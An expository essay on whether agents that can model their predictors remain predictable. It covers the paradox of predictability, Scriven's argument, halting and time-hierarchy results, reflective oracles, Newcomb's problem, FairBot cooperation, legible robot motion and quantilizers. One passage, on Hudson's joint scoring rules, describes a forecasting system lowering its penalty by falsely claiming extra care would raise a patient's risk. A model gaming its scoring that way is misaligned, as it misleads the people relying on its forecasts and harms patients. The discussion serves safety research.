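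## Can an agent that models its predictor still be predicted?

Deep Blue chose its moves without knowing what anyone expected it to play. An agent that sees a forecast before it acts can also respond to the forecast. For example, a box could have a keyboard and two lamps marked "left" and "right". If the box always lights the lamp that the forecaster didn't type, every forecast typed into it will be wrong, however able the forecaster is.

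The box needs no intelligence to make the forecaster's typed prediction wrong, because a single switch can light the opposite lamp. Vinge's Principle concerns predictors who lack the agent's skill, but this forecaster may know every wire in the box and still fail. Someone who reads the typed word can predict the lamp every time without any skill. The forecaster can also control the box, because typing "left" reliably lights the right-hand lamp.

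### The paradox of predictability

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. If the world is deterministic, meaning its past state and laws fix everything that happens next, such an intellect could calculate the whole future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if the intellect had to reveal its forecasts to a device like the box. It seems that the intellect must be right and that the device must prove it wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

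Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the paradox to a short calculation. Let P be the forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires A = P, but the device always does the opposite of the forecast, so A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, whose only solution is 1/2, but the device can only do 0 or 1.

This doesn't contradict determinism. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a forecast that will come true. Anyone who knows this can work out that it will print 0 and that the device will then output 1. Rummens and Cuypers point out that even the predictor can know this, but if it printed 1, the device would output 0. They conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only to an observer outside the universe, whose forecasts have no effects inside it. A forecast made inside the universe can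 affect what it predicts. This effect is negligible when someone calculates Jupiter's orbit, but the predictor's forecast determines the device's output.

Ismael also gives a physical reason why nobody inside the universe could be Laplace's intellect. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event an hour from now can depend on things up to a light-hour away whose current state the forecaster can't yet observe. This rules out perfect certainty about anything in the future, but it matters little for predicting a box on a table. The forecaster can't predict the box because its behavior depends on the forecast, which the forecaster would have to predict first. Ismael compares this to asking a machine, "Is the answer to this question that's about to be displayed 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct.

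Philosophers still disagree about what the paradox of predictability implies. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. In 1950, before anyone had stated the paradox in its present form, Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine can't fully predict its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. For example, a machine that keeps a complete record of its own operations must also record the recording. Popper also used Kurt Gödel's work in logic to argue that a machine can't foresee whether it will be able to answer certain mathematical questions about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a predictor that answers every such question with an error message, which would be easy to foresee.

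The philosopher Amanda Askell applied the paradox to people in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). She imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. Bob is a rebel. If the machine gives at least a 50% chance that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and otherwise he does. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob until the researchers show him its predictions. Askell argues that if people are free to choose in this way, full information about them won't always make them predictable, even if they never choose at random. She adds that this may not matter much, since it happens only when a forecast affects the thing being forecast. The argument also doesn't seem to depend much on Bob's freedom or deliberation, because a switch built to do the opposite of what is forecast would be just as hard to predict.

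### Working out a secret forecast

A forecaster can defeat the box by not typing the forecast into it, but keeping the forecast secret may not be enough against a clever person. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that such a person can sometimes work out the forecast without hearing it and then do something else.

Scriven's proof is about a chooser with at least two options who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option to take. The chooser has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the chooser will take a particular option, the chooser works this out and takes a different one. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or no forecast. If the predictor learns something new, it may be able to predict the chooser again, but only until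 the chooser learns it too.

Scriven expected some psychologists to object that a person could not defy a forecast based on complete knowledge. To answer them, he proposed an experiment in which a predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of being what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After twenty rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched the all-knowing predictor's is less than one in a million, so Scriven would almost certainly have defied at least one forecast that such a predictor would have made.

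Many capable agents do not meet the condition that the chooser cares about surprise. If Deep Blue knew that its opponent expected it to recapture a queen, it should still recapture, because both players can see the board and any other move would probably lose. Surprise is worth more when players choose secretly or at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Scriven's examples are cards, business, love and war.

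In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that the proof rests on an unstated assumption that both parties can have enough computation to finish. The amount each needs depends on how much the other uses. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the chooser on an identical computer, and the chooser works by simulating the predictor. If the predictor can calculate for ten hours, the chooser needs more than ten hours to duplicate the forecast. But to predict a chooser who calculates for eleven hours, the predictor needs more than eleven. No pair of time limits is enough for both. If the predictor can calculate longer, it finishes and is right. If the chooser can, the predictor has to guess.

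For any chooser with a fixed limit on computation, there could be a predictor with enough computation to succeed, and for any predictor there could be a chooser who escapes. Scriven wanted to make a stronger claim, that there could be a chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson considered giving the chooser unlimited time to calculate before choosing. But a predictor could then have unlimited time too, and the two might calculate forever without the chooser choosing.

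Rummens and Cuypers object that computing speed is irrelevant, because no amount of computing power helps a predictor that must reveal its forecast at a set time, early enough for the chooser to react. This is true if the chooser sees the forecast, but Lewis and Richardson's reply still holds if the chooser has to work it out. Rummens and Cuypers also suspect that a faster predictor would succeed only by waiting until the chooser no longer had time to react, which would hardly be a prediction. But the engineer described earlier, whose computer is a thousand times as fast as Deep Blue, would know Deep Blue's move almost three minutes before Deep Blue made it.

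### Programs that run their own predictors

A program doesn't need anyone to type in a forecast if it can run the predictor itself. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing used this idea to show that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a tester that, given any program and any input, correctly answers either "stops" or "runs forever".
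2. Write a program called Contrary. Given the code of some program, Contrary uses the tester to find out what that program would do if its input were its own code.
3. If the tester answers "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the tester answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own code. If the tester answers "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the tester answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
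5. The tester is wrong about Contrary, so no tester is right about every program.

Askell identifies three assumptions that this proof shares with the story of Bob: the predictor is always right, the agent always defies its forecast, and some situation brings the two together. At least one must be false. In Turing's case, the first is false. For the time traveler who tries to kill his own grandfather, people usually reject the second and conclude that he would fail.

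Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend Rice's theorem, a generalization of Turing's result, as a tool for finding limits on what people can prove about AI. Under this theorem, no method can correctly answer a question about what programs compute for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it will ever print the word "left".

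An agent that must act by a deadline always stops, so Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting it. The predictor can run it to the end. To be useful, though, the predictor has to be faster than the agent. Suppose a method, Fast, could find out in a thousand steps what any program would print within a million steps. We could then write a program that uses Fast to predict its own output, "left" or "right", and prints the other word. Running Fast takes a thousand steps, and writing out its own code and reversing the answer takes perhaps a few thousand more. The program therefore finishes well within a million steps, and Fast's prediction is wrong. The argument fails only if Fast needs nearly a million steps, because the program then runs out of time before it can print the other word.

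Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general form of this result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. In its modern version, for almost any time limit T, computers can answer some yes-or-no questions within T steps that they can't answer in much less than T/log T steps. A method that could predict every program much faster than running it would contradict the theorem, because it would answer those questions too quickly.

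Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that, as a consequence of the theorem, deciding who wins from a given chess position takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, if the board can be of any size. This limits perfect play in general but doesn't rule out a shortcut for the ordinary 8×8 board.

### Why a particular agent may still be predictable

These proofs build a different troublesome program for each predictor, rather than one program that every predictor gets wrong. The program that defies Fast always prints the same word on the same input. If that word is "right", a program that only prints "right" predicts it correctly on that input. For any single yes-or-no case, one of two such trivial programs is correct, although the theorems don't help us find out which.

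We can also often prove that a particular program will stop, as a commenter on *Diagonalization*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety writer Oliver Habryka, pointed out. A program that counts to ten and then stops is an easy example. Turing's theorem doesn't settle whether a given agent, such as Deep Blue, is that easy to predict or practically impossible to predict. Deep Blue doesn't simulate the person predicting it, so it can't defy a forecast the way the program in Turing's proof does. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out any of the shortcuts described earlier, such as skipping useless lines of play.

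The theorems don't support Vinge's Principle either, because they don't involve competence. The program that defies Fast achieves nothing by doing so. The proofs are relevant to an agent that has some reason to defy a prediction of its behavior and can run, or reason accurately about, the method used to make it.

An agent may benefit from defying predictions about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. Before choosing, it looks for proofs of what it would get from each option. If it searches long enough, it can prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program never takes the $10, and in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Researchers have proposed a rule that makes the program immediately take any option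 it proves it won't take. As long as its logic proves only true statements, the program can then never prove in advance that it won't take an option.

### Two agents that predict each other

Habryka calls one agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can easily predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to those predictions. The more competent agent can then treat the other as part of its surroundings. It considers each action it could take, works out how the other agent would respond, and chooses the action with the best result. Habryka calls this "diagonalizing" against the less competent agent, after a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

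Two players can't both predict each other perfectly in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Ann predicts that Ben will play rock, so she chooses paper. If Ben predicts her choice, he plays scissors instead, and Ann's prediction was wrong.

Habryka's definition, like the earlier proposal to define intelligence as the ability to predict, makes the link between intelligence and prediction true by definition. He admits that it describes an extreme case. In practice the larger agent has to learn how the smaller one works, build a model of it, and search for actions that exploit it, and the smaller agent can obstruct each step. One commenter warned that deliberately odd behavior won't help an agent whose opponent has already modeled it completely, because the opponent will have predicted that too.

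Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, doubted that agents can in general be ranked by size in this way. Two programs can each contain a full description of the other. For example, a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program. But if each runs the other and waits for the result, neither will finish. Two agents that want to cooperate may still be able to prove things about each other without a full simulation, and a contradiction arises only if one of them acts against the other's prediction.

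The physicist David Wolpert proved a version of the same limit that doesn't depend on computing power. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite his work as extending such limits from logic to devices that observe, predict, remember or control parts of the physical world they belong to. Suppose devices A and B each answer yes-or-no questions, and people can choose the two devices' questions independently. Someone could then ask A "Will B say yes?" and B "Will A say no?" A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one device must sometimes be wrong. A could still always be right about B.

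In 1997 John Nachbar found a related problem for players who learn about each other by repeating the same game. Each starts with beliefs about which strategies the other might be using, updates them after every round, and always plays the best reply to the current beliefs. Nachbar showed for a large class of games that if both players consider a wide enough range of strategies possible, their best replies fall outside that range, so each uses a strategy the other never considered. As a rough analogy, if two players both consider only opponents who calculate for up to an hour, working out the best reply to them may take longer than an hour.

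Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a stronger argument in 2001, using a game in which two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ann believes that Ben will show heads 51% of the time, her best reply is to show heads every time. Ben will notice and show tails, so her forecast will be badly wrong. Ann would be indifferent between heads and tails only if Ben showed heads exactly half the time. If she secretly earned 1.02 points for matching on heads and 1 point for matching on tails, Ben would have to show heads about 49.5% of the time to keep her indifferent, and he has no way to know that.

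Foster and Young proved that in some games where payoffs are uncertain, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use. Their forecasts repeatedly miss by a substantial margin, because each player's use of a forecast changes what the other does. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists the unpredictability of rational agents among its proved results. Foster and Young's result depends on players who react to the slightest advantage. In later work, they found that players who only roughly maximize their winnings can learn to predict each other well most of the time.

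### Keeping a forecast from the agent

The simplest way to predict Bob is to write the forecast down and keep it sealed until he has acted. As Scriven acknowledges, a secret forecast is still a forecast. It fails only if the agent can work it out, so a forecaster with more computing power or better information than the agent can succeed where an equally capable one would fail.

It may be hard to use a forecast without revealing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's terrible record and refuses to sell him cover. The driver concludes that the agent expects him to crash again, drives more carefully and doesn't crash. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret information about an opponent to save it until the gain would be very large, because using it once will probably reveal it.

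### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

Most people are less contrary than Bob. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a person who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbor repair a shed tomorrow. If he sees no reason not to help, he will, and the correct prediction hardly seems to reduce his freedom.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, makes a similar argument about people who believe a forecast of their own choice. Suppose a close friend whose judgment you trust tells you that you will decide to adopt a child. You still have to decide, because the forecast is evidence about what you will do and not a reason to do it. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, your confidence in the forecast may grow. You can regard the decision as certain as long as you see that the result depends on your decision.

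Even when people react against a forecast, the forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon showed how this could work for elections. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote without a published forecast, but loses half a point to sympathy for the underdog for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 54%, the candidate loses two points and gets 52%. If the pollster instead publishes 52.7%, the candidate loses about 1.3 points and gets 52.7%, so the forecast is correct.

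If the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is announced. A forecast of 0% can't lead to a result below 0%, and a forecast of 100% can't lead to a result above 100%, so the forecast and the result must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar argument about prices in 1954. If farmers hear that wheat will be expensive, they plant more of it, and the price falls. If the eventual price equals $9 minus half the forecast, a forecast of $8 leads to a price of $5, but a forecast of $6 leads to a price of $6.

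Scriven objects that people's reactions may change abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote, but 6% of all voters abandon him as soon as a forecast shows him winning. He then gets 48% after any forecast above 50% and 54% after any other, so every forecast is wrong. If only 3% abandoned him, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Simon's pollster also has to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they would react to one. A rich person who found out the same things and wanted to embarrass the pollster could change the result.

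Some situations have more than one correct forecast. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if they believe a forecast that the bank will survive, it probably will. The forecaster therefore has some power over which forecast comes true. Ismael points out that a machine can give any answer to the question "What is the answer that is about to be displayed?" and be right.

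*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) examines the dangers of training AI systems to be accurate when their forecasts affect the outcome. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the system predicts 90%, these patients get extra care and only 20% die. If it predicts 20%, they don't, and 90% die. The forecast with the smallest average error is 70%, which is just low enough to deny them care.

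The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But the system is scored only on the option the hospital chooses, and a 90% risk is easier to forecast well than a 20% risk. Under a common rule that penalizes squared error, an honest forecast gets an average penalty of 0.09 for the 90% risk and 0.16 for the 20% risk. The system can therefore score better by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. Hudson's solution is to ask at least two systems and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. No system then gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because this helps all of them equally.

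### Oracles that answer with probabilities

Scriven believed that contrary choosers could also defeat forecasts of probabilities. If someone forecasts that the chooser will pick an option r% of the time, the chooser can pick it (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because the forecast is then correct. One half is also the solution to Rummens and Cuypers' equation, where it made no sense as an action.

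Bob's rule has no such solution, because he refuses if the forecast is exactly 50%, which makes the true probability zero. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a way around this using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether the probability that some program will output 1 is greater than a given number. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater and "no" if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds are needed.

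Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

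Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can handle all such programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Two players who use it to reason about each other in rock-paper-scissors can each correctly assign a one-third probability to each of the other's options, but neither knows what the other will play next. The oracle can therefore give correct probabilities for contrary agents, but predicting their exact moves remains impossible.

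No computer program can be a reflective oracle, because access to one would let programs answer questions that Turing proved unanswerable in general. But in 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a computer can approximate one more and more closely if it runs for long enough. They used such an oracle to define a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow and the best replies to beliefs about that set. This avoids the conflict that Nachbar found, but only for players who can consult the oracle.

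## Can a smarter agent choose to be predictable, and what does it give up?

A capable agent can choose to make only moves that an observer can foresee. Deep Blue's engineers could have made it play whatever a certain club player would choose in each position. That player could then have predicted every move, but Kasparov would have won easily.

### The price of being foreseen

The cost of predictability is what an agent loses by restricting itself in this way:

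cost = V(best policy) − V(best policy that the observer can foresee).

An observer who can predict an agent's every move unaided could also make those moves. An agent that chooses to be this predictable therefore can't average a higher score than the best the observer could get alone. If the agent would otherwise score 0.9 and the observer's best is 0.5, the agent gives up at least 0.4 points a game, which is its whole advantage. It need not give up more if it knows what the observer would play, because it can make the same moves.

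A smarter agent gives up much less if it is only mostly predictable. In Keren's experiment, a White player who made 1500-level moves, apart from four well-timed engine moves, scored 0.907 points per game. The engine at full strength would score almost one point per game against the same opponent. So it could play like an ordinary player on nine moves in ten and lose only about 0.09 points per game. If an overseer insisted on foreseeing every move, the engine would have to play those four at the 1500 level too, and would lose another 0.39.

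A fully predictable agent can still be worth having, because predictability limits only how well it chooses, not its speed, reliability or strength. Suppose an AI system sorts invoices exactly as a careful clerk would. At one second each, it finishes 1,000 invoices in about 17 minutes, while the clerk, at a minute each, needs almost 17 hours. If the clerk also misfiles 2% of them through tiredness, the system avoids 20 errors, although the clerk could have predicted any single decision by checking that invoice carefully.

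An agent with a predictable policy can also keep the benefit of private information. A patient who has read the guideline a doctor follows knows which drug goes with which test result. Until the result arrives, the patient knows the doctor's policy but can't predict the drug.

When several moves are equally good, the agent can make itself predictable without playing any worse. A chess engine with five winning moves could always play the one whose notation comes first alphabetically. It would win just as often, and anyone with the endgame tables could predict its move.

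### When an opponent can use the forecast

The subtraction above assumes that nobody acts on the forecast. If somebody does, being foreseen can cost far more, or it can pay.

Being predictable hurts a player most in matching pennies, the coin game that Foster and Young studied. Suppose the loser pays the winner a dollar each round, and Ann wins when the coins match. If she foresees Ben's choice, she copies it and he loses a dollar every time, however clever he is otherwise.

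Suppose instead that Ben follows a mixed strategy, a policy that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. He shows heads with probability p, and Ann knows p but not how each toss will land. Showing heads earns her 2p − 1 dollars a round on average, and showing tails earns her 1 − 2p. She takes the better of the two, so Ben's average loss is

|2p − 1| dollars a round.

At p = 0.6 he loses an average of 20 cents a round. At p = 0.5 he breaks even, and telling Ann the number doesn't change that. She then knows his whole policy, and the only reason she can't predict his next move is that she can't foresee the coin toss. More skill wouldn't help her, so a beginner with a fair coin won't lose on average at this game against any opponent, however intelligent.

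In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any two-player game with finitely many options, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy they can announce without worsening the average result they can guarantee. Such a strategy can still lose on average. If Ann won three dollars for matching on heads, Ben's best mixture would show heads one time in three, and he would lose an average of 33 cents a round. Hiding the mixture wouldn't reduce that loss if Ann played well.

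Chess players move in turn and see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomize its moves. It could publish its reply to every position and no opponent could exploit the list. Deep Blue was not perfect. Someone with an exact copy could have searched for a year for one game that it loses, then repeated that game and won for as long as Deep Blue answered the same way. Ordinary good behavior can also be exploited when it is predictable. Drivers who know that a self-driving car always gives way can repeatedly pull out in front of it.

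### Outthinking the predictor

An agent benefits from being predictable when others reward it for what they expect it to do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the clear box.

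In a variant of Newcomb's problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It can work out the forecast before it chooses, so it knows what the closed box contains. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether or not the closed box is empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that the predictor can rely on to take only the closed box gets $1,000,000.

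*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on an AI safety forum, presents this as a problem in which extra computing power seems to hurt. It describes two formal cases. The one in which the agent loses is based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. In both, the agent and the predictor choose by searching for mathematical proofs about each other. One searches without limit, using the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other searches only proofs up to a certain length, but uses stronger axioms, which imply that whatever the standard axioms prove is true.

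The agent searches for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

Things go well when the predictor has unlimited search and the agent has the stronger axioms. The agent can then prove that the predictor will be right about it. It finds no proof that any action brings $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking only the closed box brings $1,000,000, so it takes only that box. The predictor, which can trace the agent's whole calculation, has filled the box.

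In the other case, the agent and the predictor swap places, so the agent can trace the predictor's whole calculation. If the predictor had filled the closed box, the agent would prove that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If the predictor had left it empty, the agent would prove that taking both brings $1,000. Either way, the agent would take both. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

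A commenter on the post points out that in the losing case the agent's axioms can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. Many philosophers would say the same of Newcomb's problem in general, since the choice can't change what is already in the box. On their view, the predictor pays people for choosing badly. But an agent that knew it would face such predictors would still do better to commit beforehand to taking one box, in a way the predictors can see. If the predictor runs the agent's program for a million steps and leaves the box empty unless the program has finished, a strong agent has to decide within those million steps. It gives up the use of its ability in that decision but not in others.

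### Cooperation by proof

The predictor in the losing case foresees a stronger agent's choice by reasoning about its program. The same method can help both sides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player always gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once.

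The outcome can change if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Several researchers described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. When two copies meet, each can predict the other's move, and both get 2 points. But adding a single comment to one program's code is enough to make both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that is less particular. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and one would expect both searches to fail. In fact both programs cooperate, by an argument that Slepnev found:

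1. From the code, the formal system that both programs use can prove that each FairBot will cooperate if there is a proof that the other will.
2. Let M be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If the system proves M, it also proves each half of M, so each FairBot finds the proof it wants and cooperates. The system can therefore prove "if M is provable, then M is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove such a sentence only if it can prove M itself.
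4. So M is provable, each FairBot finds a proof, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stops a designer from proving that a successor's proofs are trustworthy, here helps the programs cooperate. It doesn't support mutual defection in the same way, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects only when it finds none.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its formal system proves only true statements. But it does cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 2 points when defecting would have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and earns 3 points by defecting against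 the program that cooperates with everyone.

These programs search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for programs that stop searching at a fixed length. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do, and all either guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid reason for the right answer.

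Critch's programs can cooperate even when their limits on proof length differ. If one searches proofs of up to a million characters and the other up to a trillion, the weaker program can't repeat the stronger one's search. Both will still cooperate if both limits exceed a certain threshold, which Critch proves exists but doesn't calculate. This works because one general proof covers every pair of limits above the threshold. Applying it to a particular pair adds little more than the characters needed to write the two limits, and a trillion takes only about forty binary digits.

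So the weaker program makes an exact prediction about a stronger one. Critch imagines the two running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment, each having already proved what the other will print. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle because cooperating takes no skill. The weaker program could have printed the same word itself, and it only had to find out which of two words the stronger one would print.

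The stronger program gives up decision rules that are too complex for the weaker FairBot to analyze. If it used its trillion characters on such a rule, the weaker FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect, and the stronger program would get at most 1 point instead of 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof in a study of agents that take each other's programs as input, and uses it to argue that neither of two FairBots can gain by switching to another program. If one switches to defecting, the change is visible in its code, so the other defects too.

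Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and that the calculations may be far too long to run. They also describe a family of increasingly slow FairBots, and show that if a program in their class defects against an opponent that always defects, it will fail to cooperate with the slowest members of that family. No single program can do best against every opponent, since somebody can always write an opponent that cooperates with all programs except that one.

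Programs that can predict each other may still be hard for people to predict, even for someone who has read all of their code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found designs that look as if they should defect against each other but cooperate, and others that look as if they should cooperate but defect.

### Robots that show where they are going

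Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two qualities of robot motion that can conflict. Motion is predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect that path, and legible if someone watching the path can quickly tell what the goal is.

A small calculation in the spirit of their model shows how. Two cups stand 60 centimeters in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimeters left of center and the other 10 centimeters right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. Suppose the observer thinks that detours are unlikely, so that the probability of a goal, given the path so far, is proportional to

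e^(−0.2 d),

where d is the number of extra centimeters the robot will have traveled if that is its goal and it goes straight there from now on. The most predictable path is a straight line. Halfway along it, the right-hand cup implies no detour and the left-hand cup implies one of 3.1 centimeters, so the observer is only 65% sure that the robot wants the right-hand cup. If the hand instead swings out so that it is 10 centimeters further right at the halfway point, the observer is 85% sure. The path is 3.1 centimeters longer, or about 5%, and nobody who knew the goal would have drawn it.

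Swinging further out would keep raising the formula's legibility score, but it wouldn't keep making the motion clearer to people. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the path could depart from the expected one. In tests with novice users, legibility rose significantly within the limit. Beyond it, people found the motion confusing and became less sure of the robot's intention. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested both kinds of motion in a task that a person and a robot did together, and found that they improved performance and people's trust and comfort.

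A reaching robot gives up very little by taking a legible path, since it knows little about reaching that the observer doesn't. The path lets the observer predict the robot's destination but not its exact route, which is usually the most that observers can predict about a smarter agent.

### Penalties for being hard to predict

Developers can also train an agent to be predictable. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, changed what the agent tries to maximize from its total reward to

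total reward − k × entropy rate.

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 choice has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state of the world, given the states before it. The number k sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability.

They tried this on a simulated car that drives in highway traffic, earning reward for driving at the desired speed and losing it for collisions. The first row of the table shows results for a standard training method, and the other rows show results for the same method with the penalty. The last column is the average reward divided by the average length of a drive.

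| Training | Total reward | Steps per drive | Average speed | Entropy rate | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 | 0.77 |
| k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 | 0.74 |
| k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 | 0.71 |

(The entropy rates can be negative because the car's position and speed vary continuously.) The penalized cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k = 1 they gave up about 10% of their speed and 9% of their reward per step, but their drives lasted longer, presumably because they crashed less, and their total reward was 11% higher. That gain is uncertain, since the unpenalized car's total varied by 6.74 either way, compared with 2.05 for the penalized car. On a roundabout, the penalty instead made the cars drive fast and steadily, because leaving was the quickest way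 to reduce uncertainty.

Such a penalty would not make Deep Blue's moves foreseeable. If neither an agent nor its world ever randomizes, the entropy rate is zero, however deep the agent's reasons are. In practice, the penalty is on the error of a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. In chess, the current position and the move determine the next position, so no move would incur a penalty. If the model also had to predict the opponent's reply, the penalty would push the program toward exchanges and checks that leave the opponent little choice. That would make the game easier to follow without making the program's own choices any easier to guess.

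To reduce Vingean uncertainty, a penalty would have to score the agent by how well a weaker forecaster could predict its action without being told it. The agent would then incur the loss defined at the start, because as k grew, its choices would approach what the forecaster could have chosen.

### Drawing from the better part of a known distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a different compromise in 2015 while working at MIRI. She was concerned with agents that pursue a goal too single-mindedly. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution P, such as the plans human traders would come up with, each with its usual frequency. It ranks the plans by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the best fraction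 q, keeping their relative frequencies.

No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every plan a.

The same factor limits expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody thought to measure. If one human plan in 10,000 would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing it on each try, whereas an agent that always picks the most profitable plan might crash it every time.

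Suppose a chess position has three moves, with a 70%, 50% and 20% chance of winning, and players at some level choose them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, respectively. These players win 47% of the time on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 plays the best move 60% of the time and the middle one 40%, so it wins 62% of the time. An agent that always finds the best move wins 70% of the time. The quantilizer gives up 8 percentage points. In return, an observer who knows how often the players choose each move, but not which move is best, can be sure that the quantilizer is at most twice as likely as they are to choose any given move.

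That guarantee is about probabilities and doesn't let the observer predict the agent's exact move. But it holds no matter how much better the agent is than the observer at ranking plans, which is true of few other forecasts about a smarter agent.

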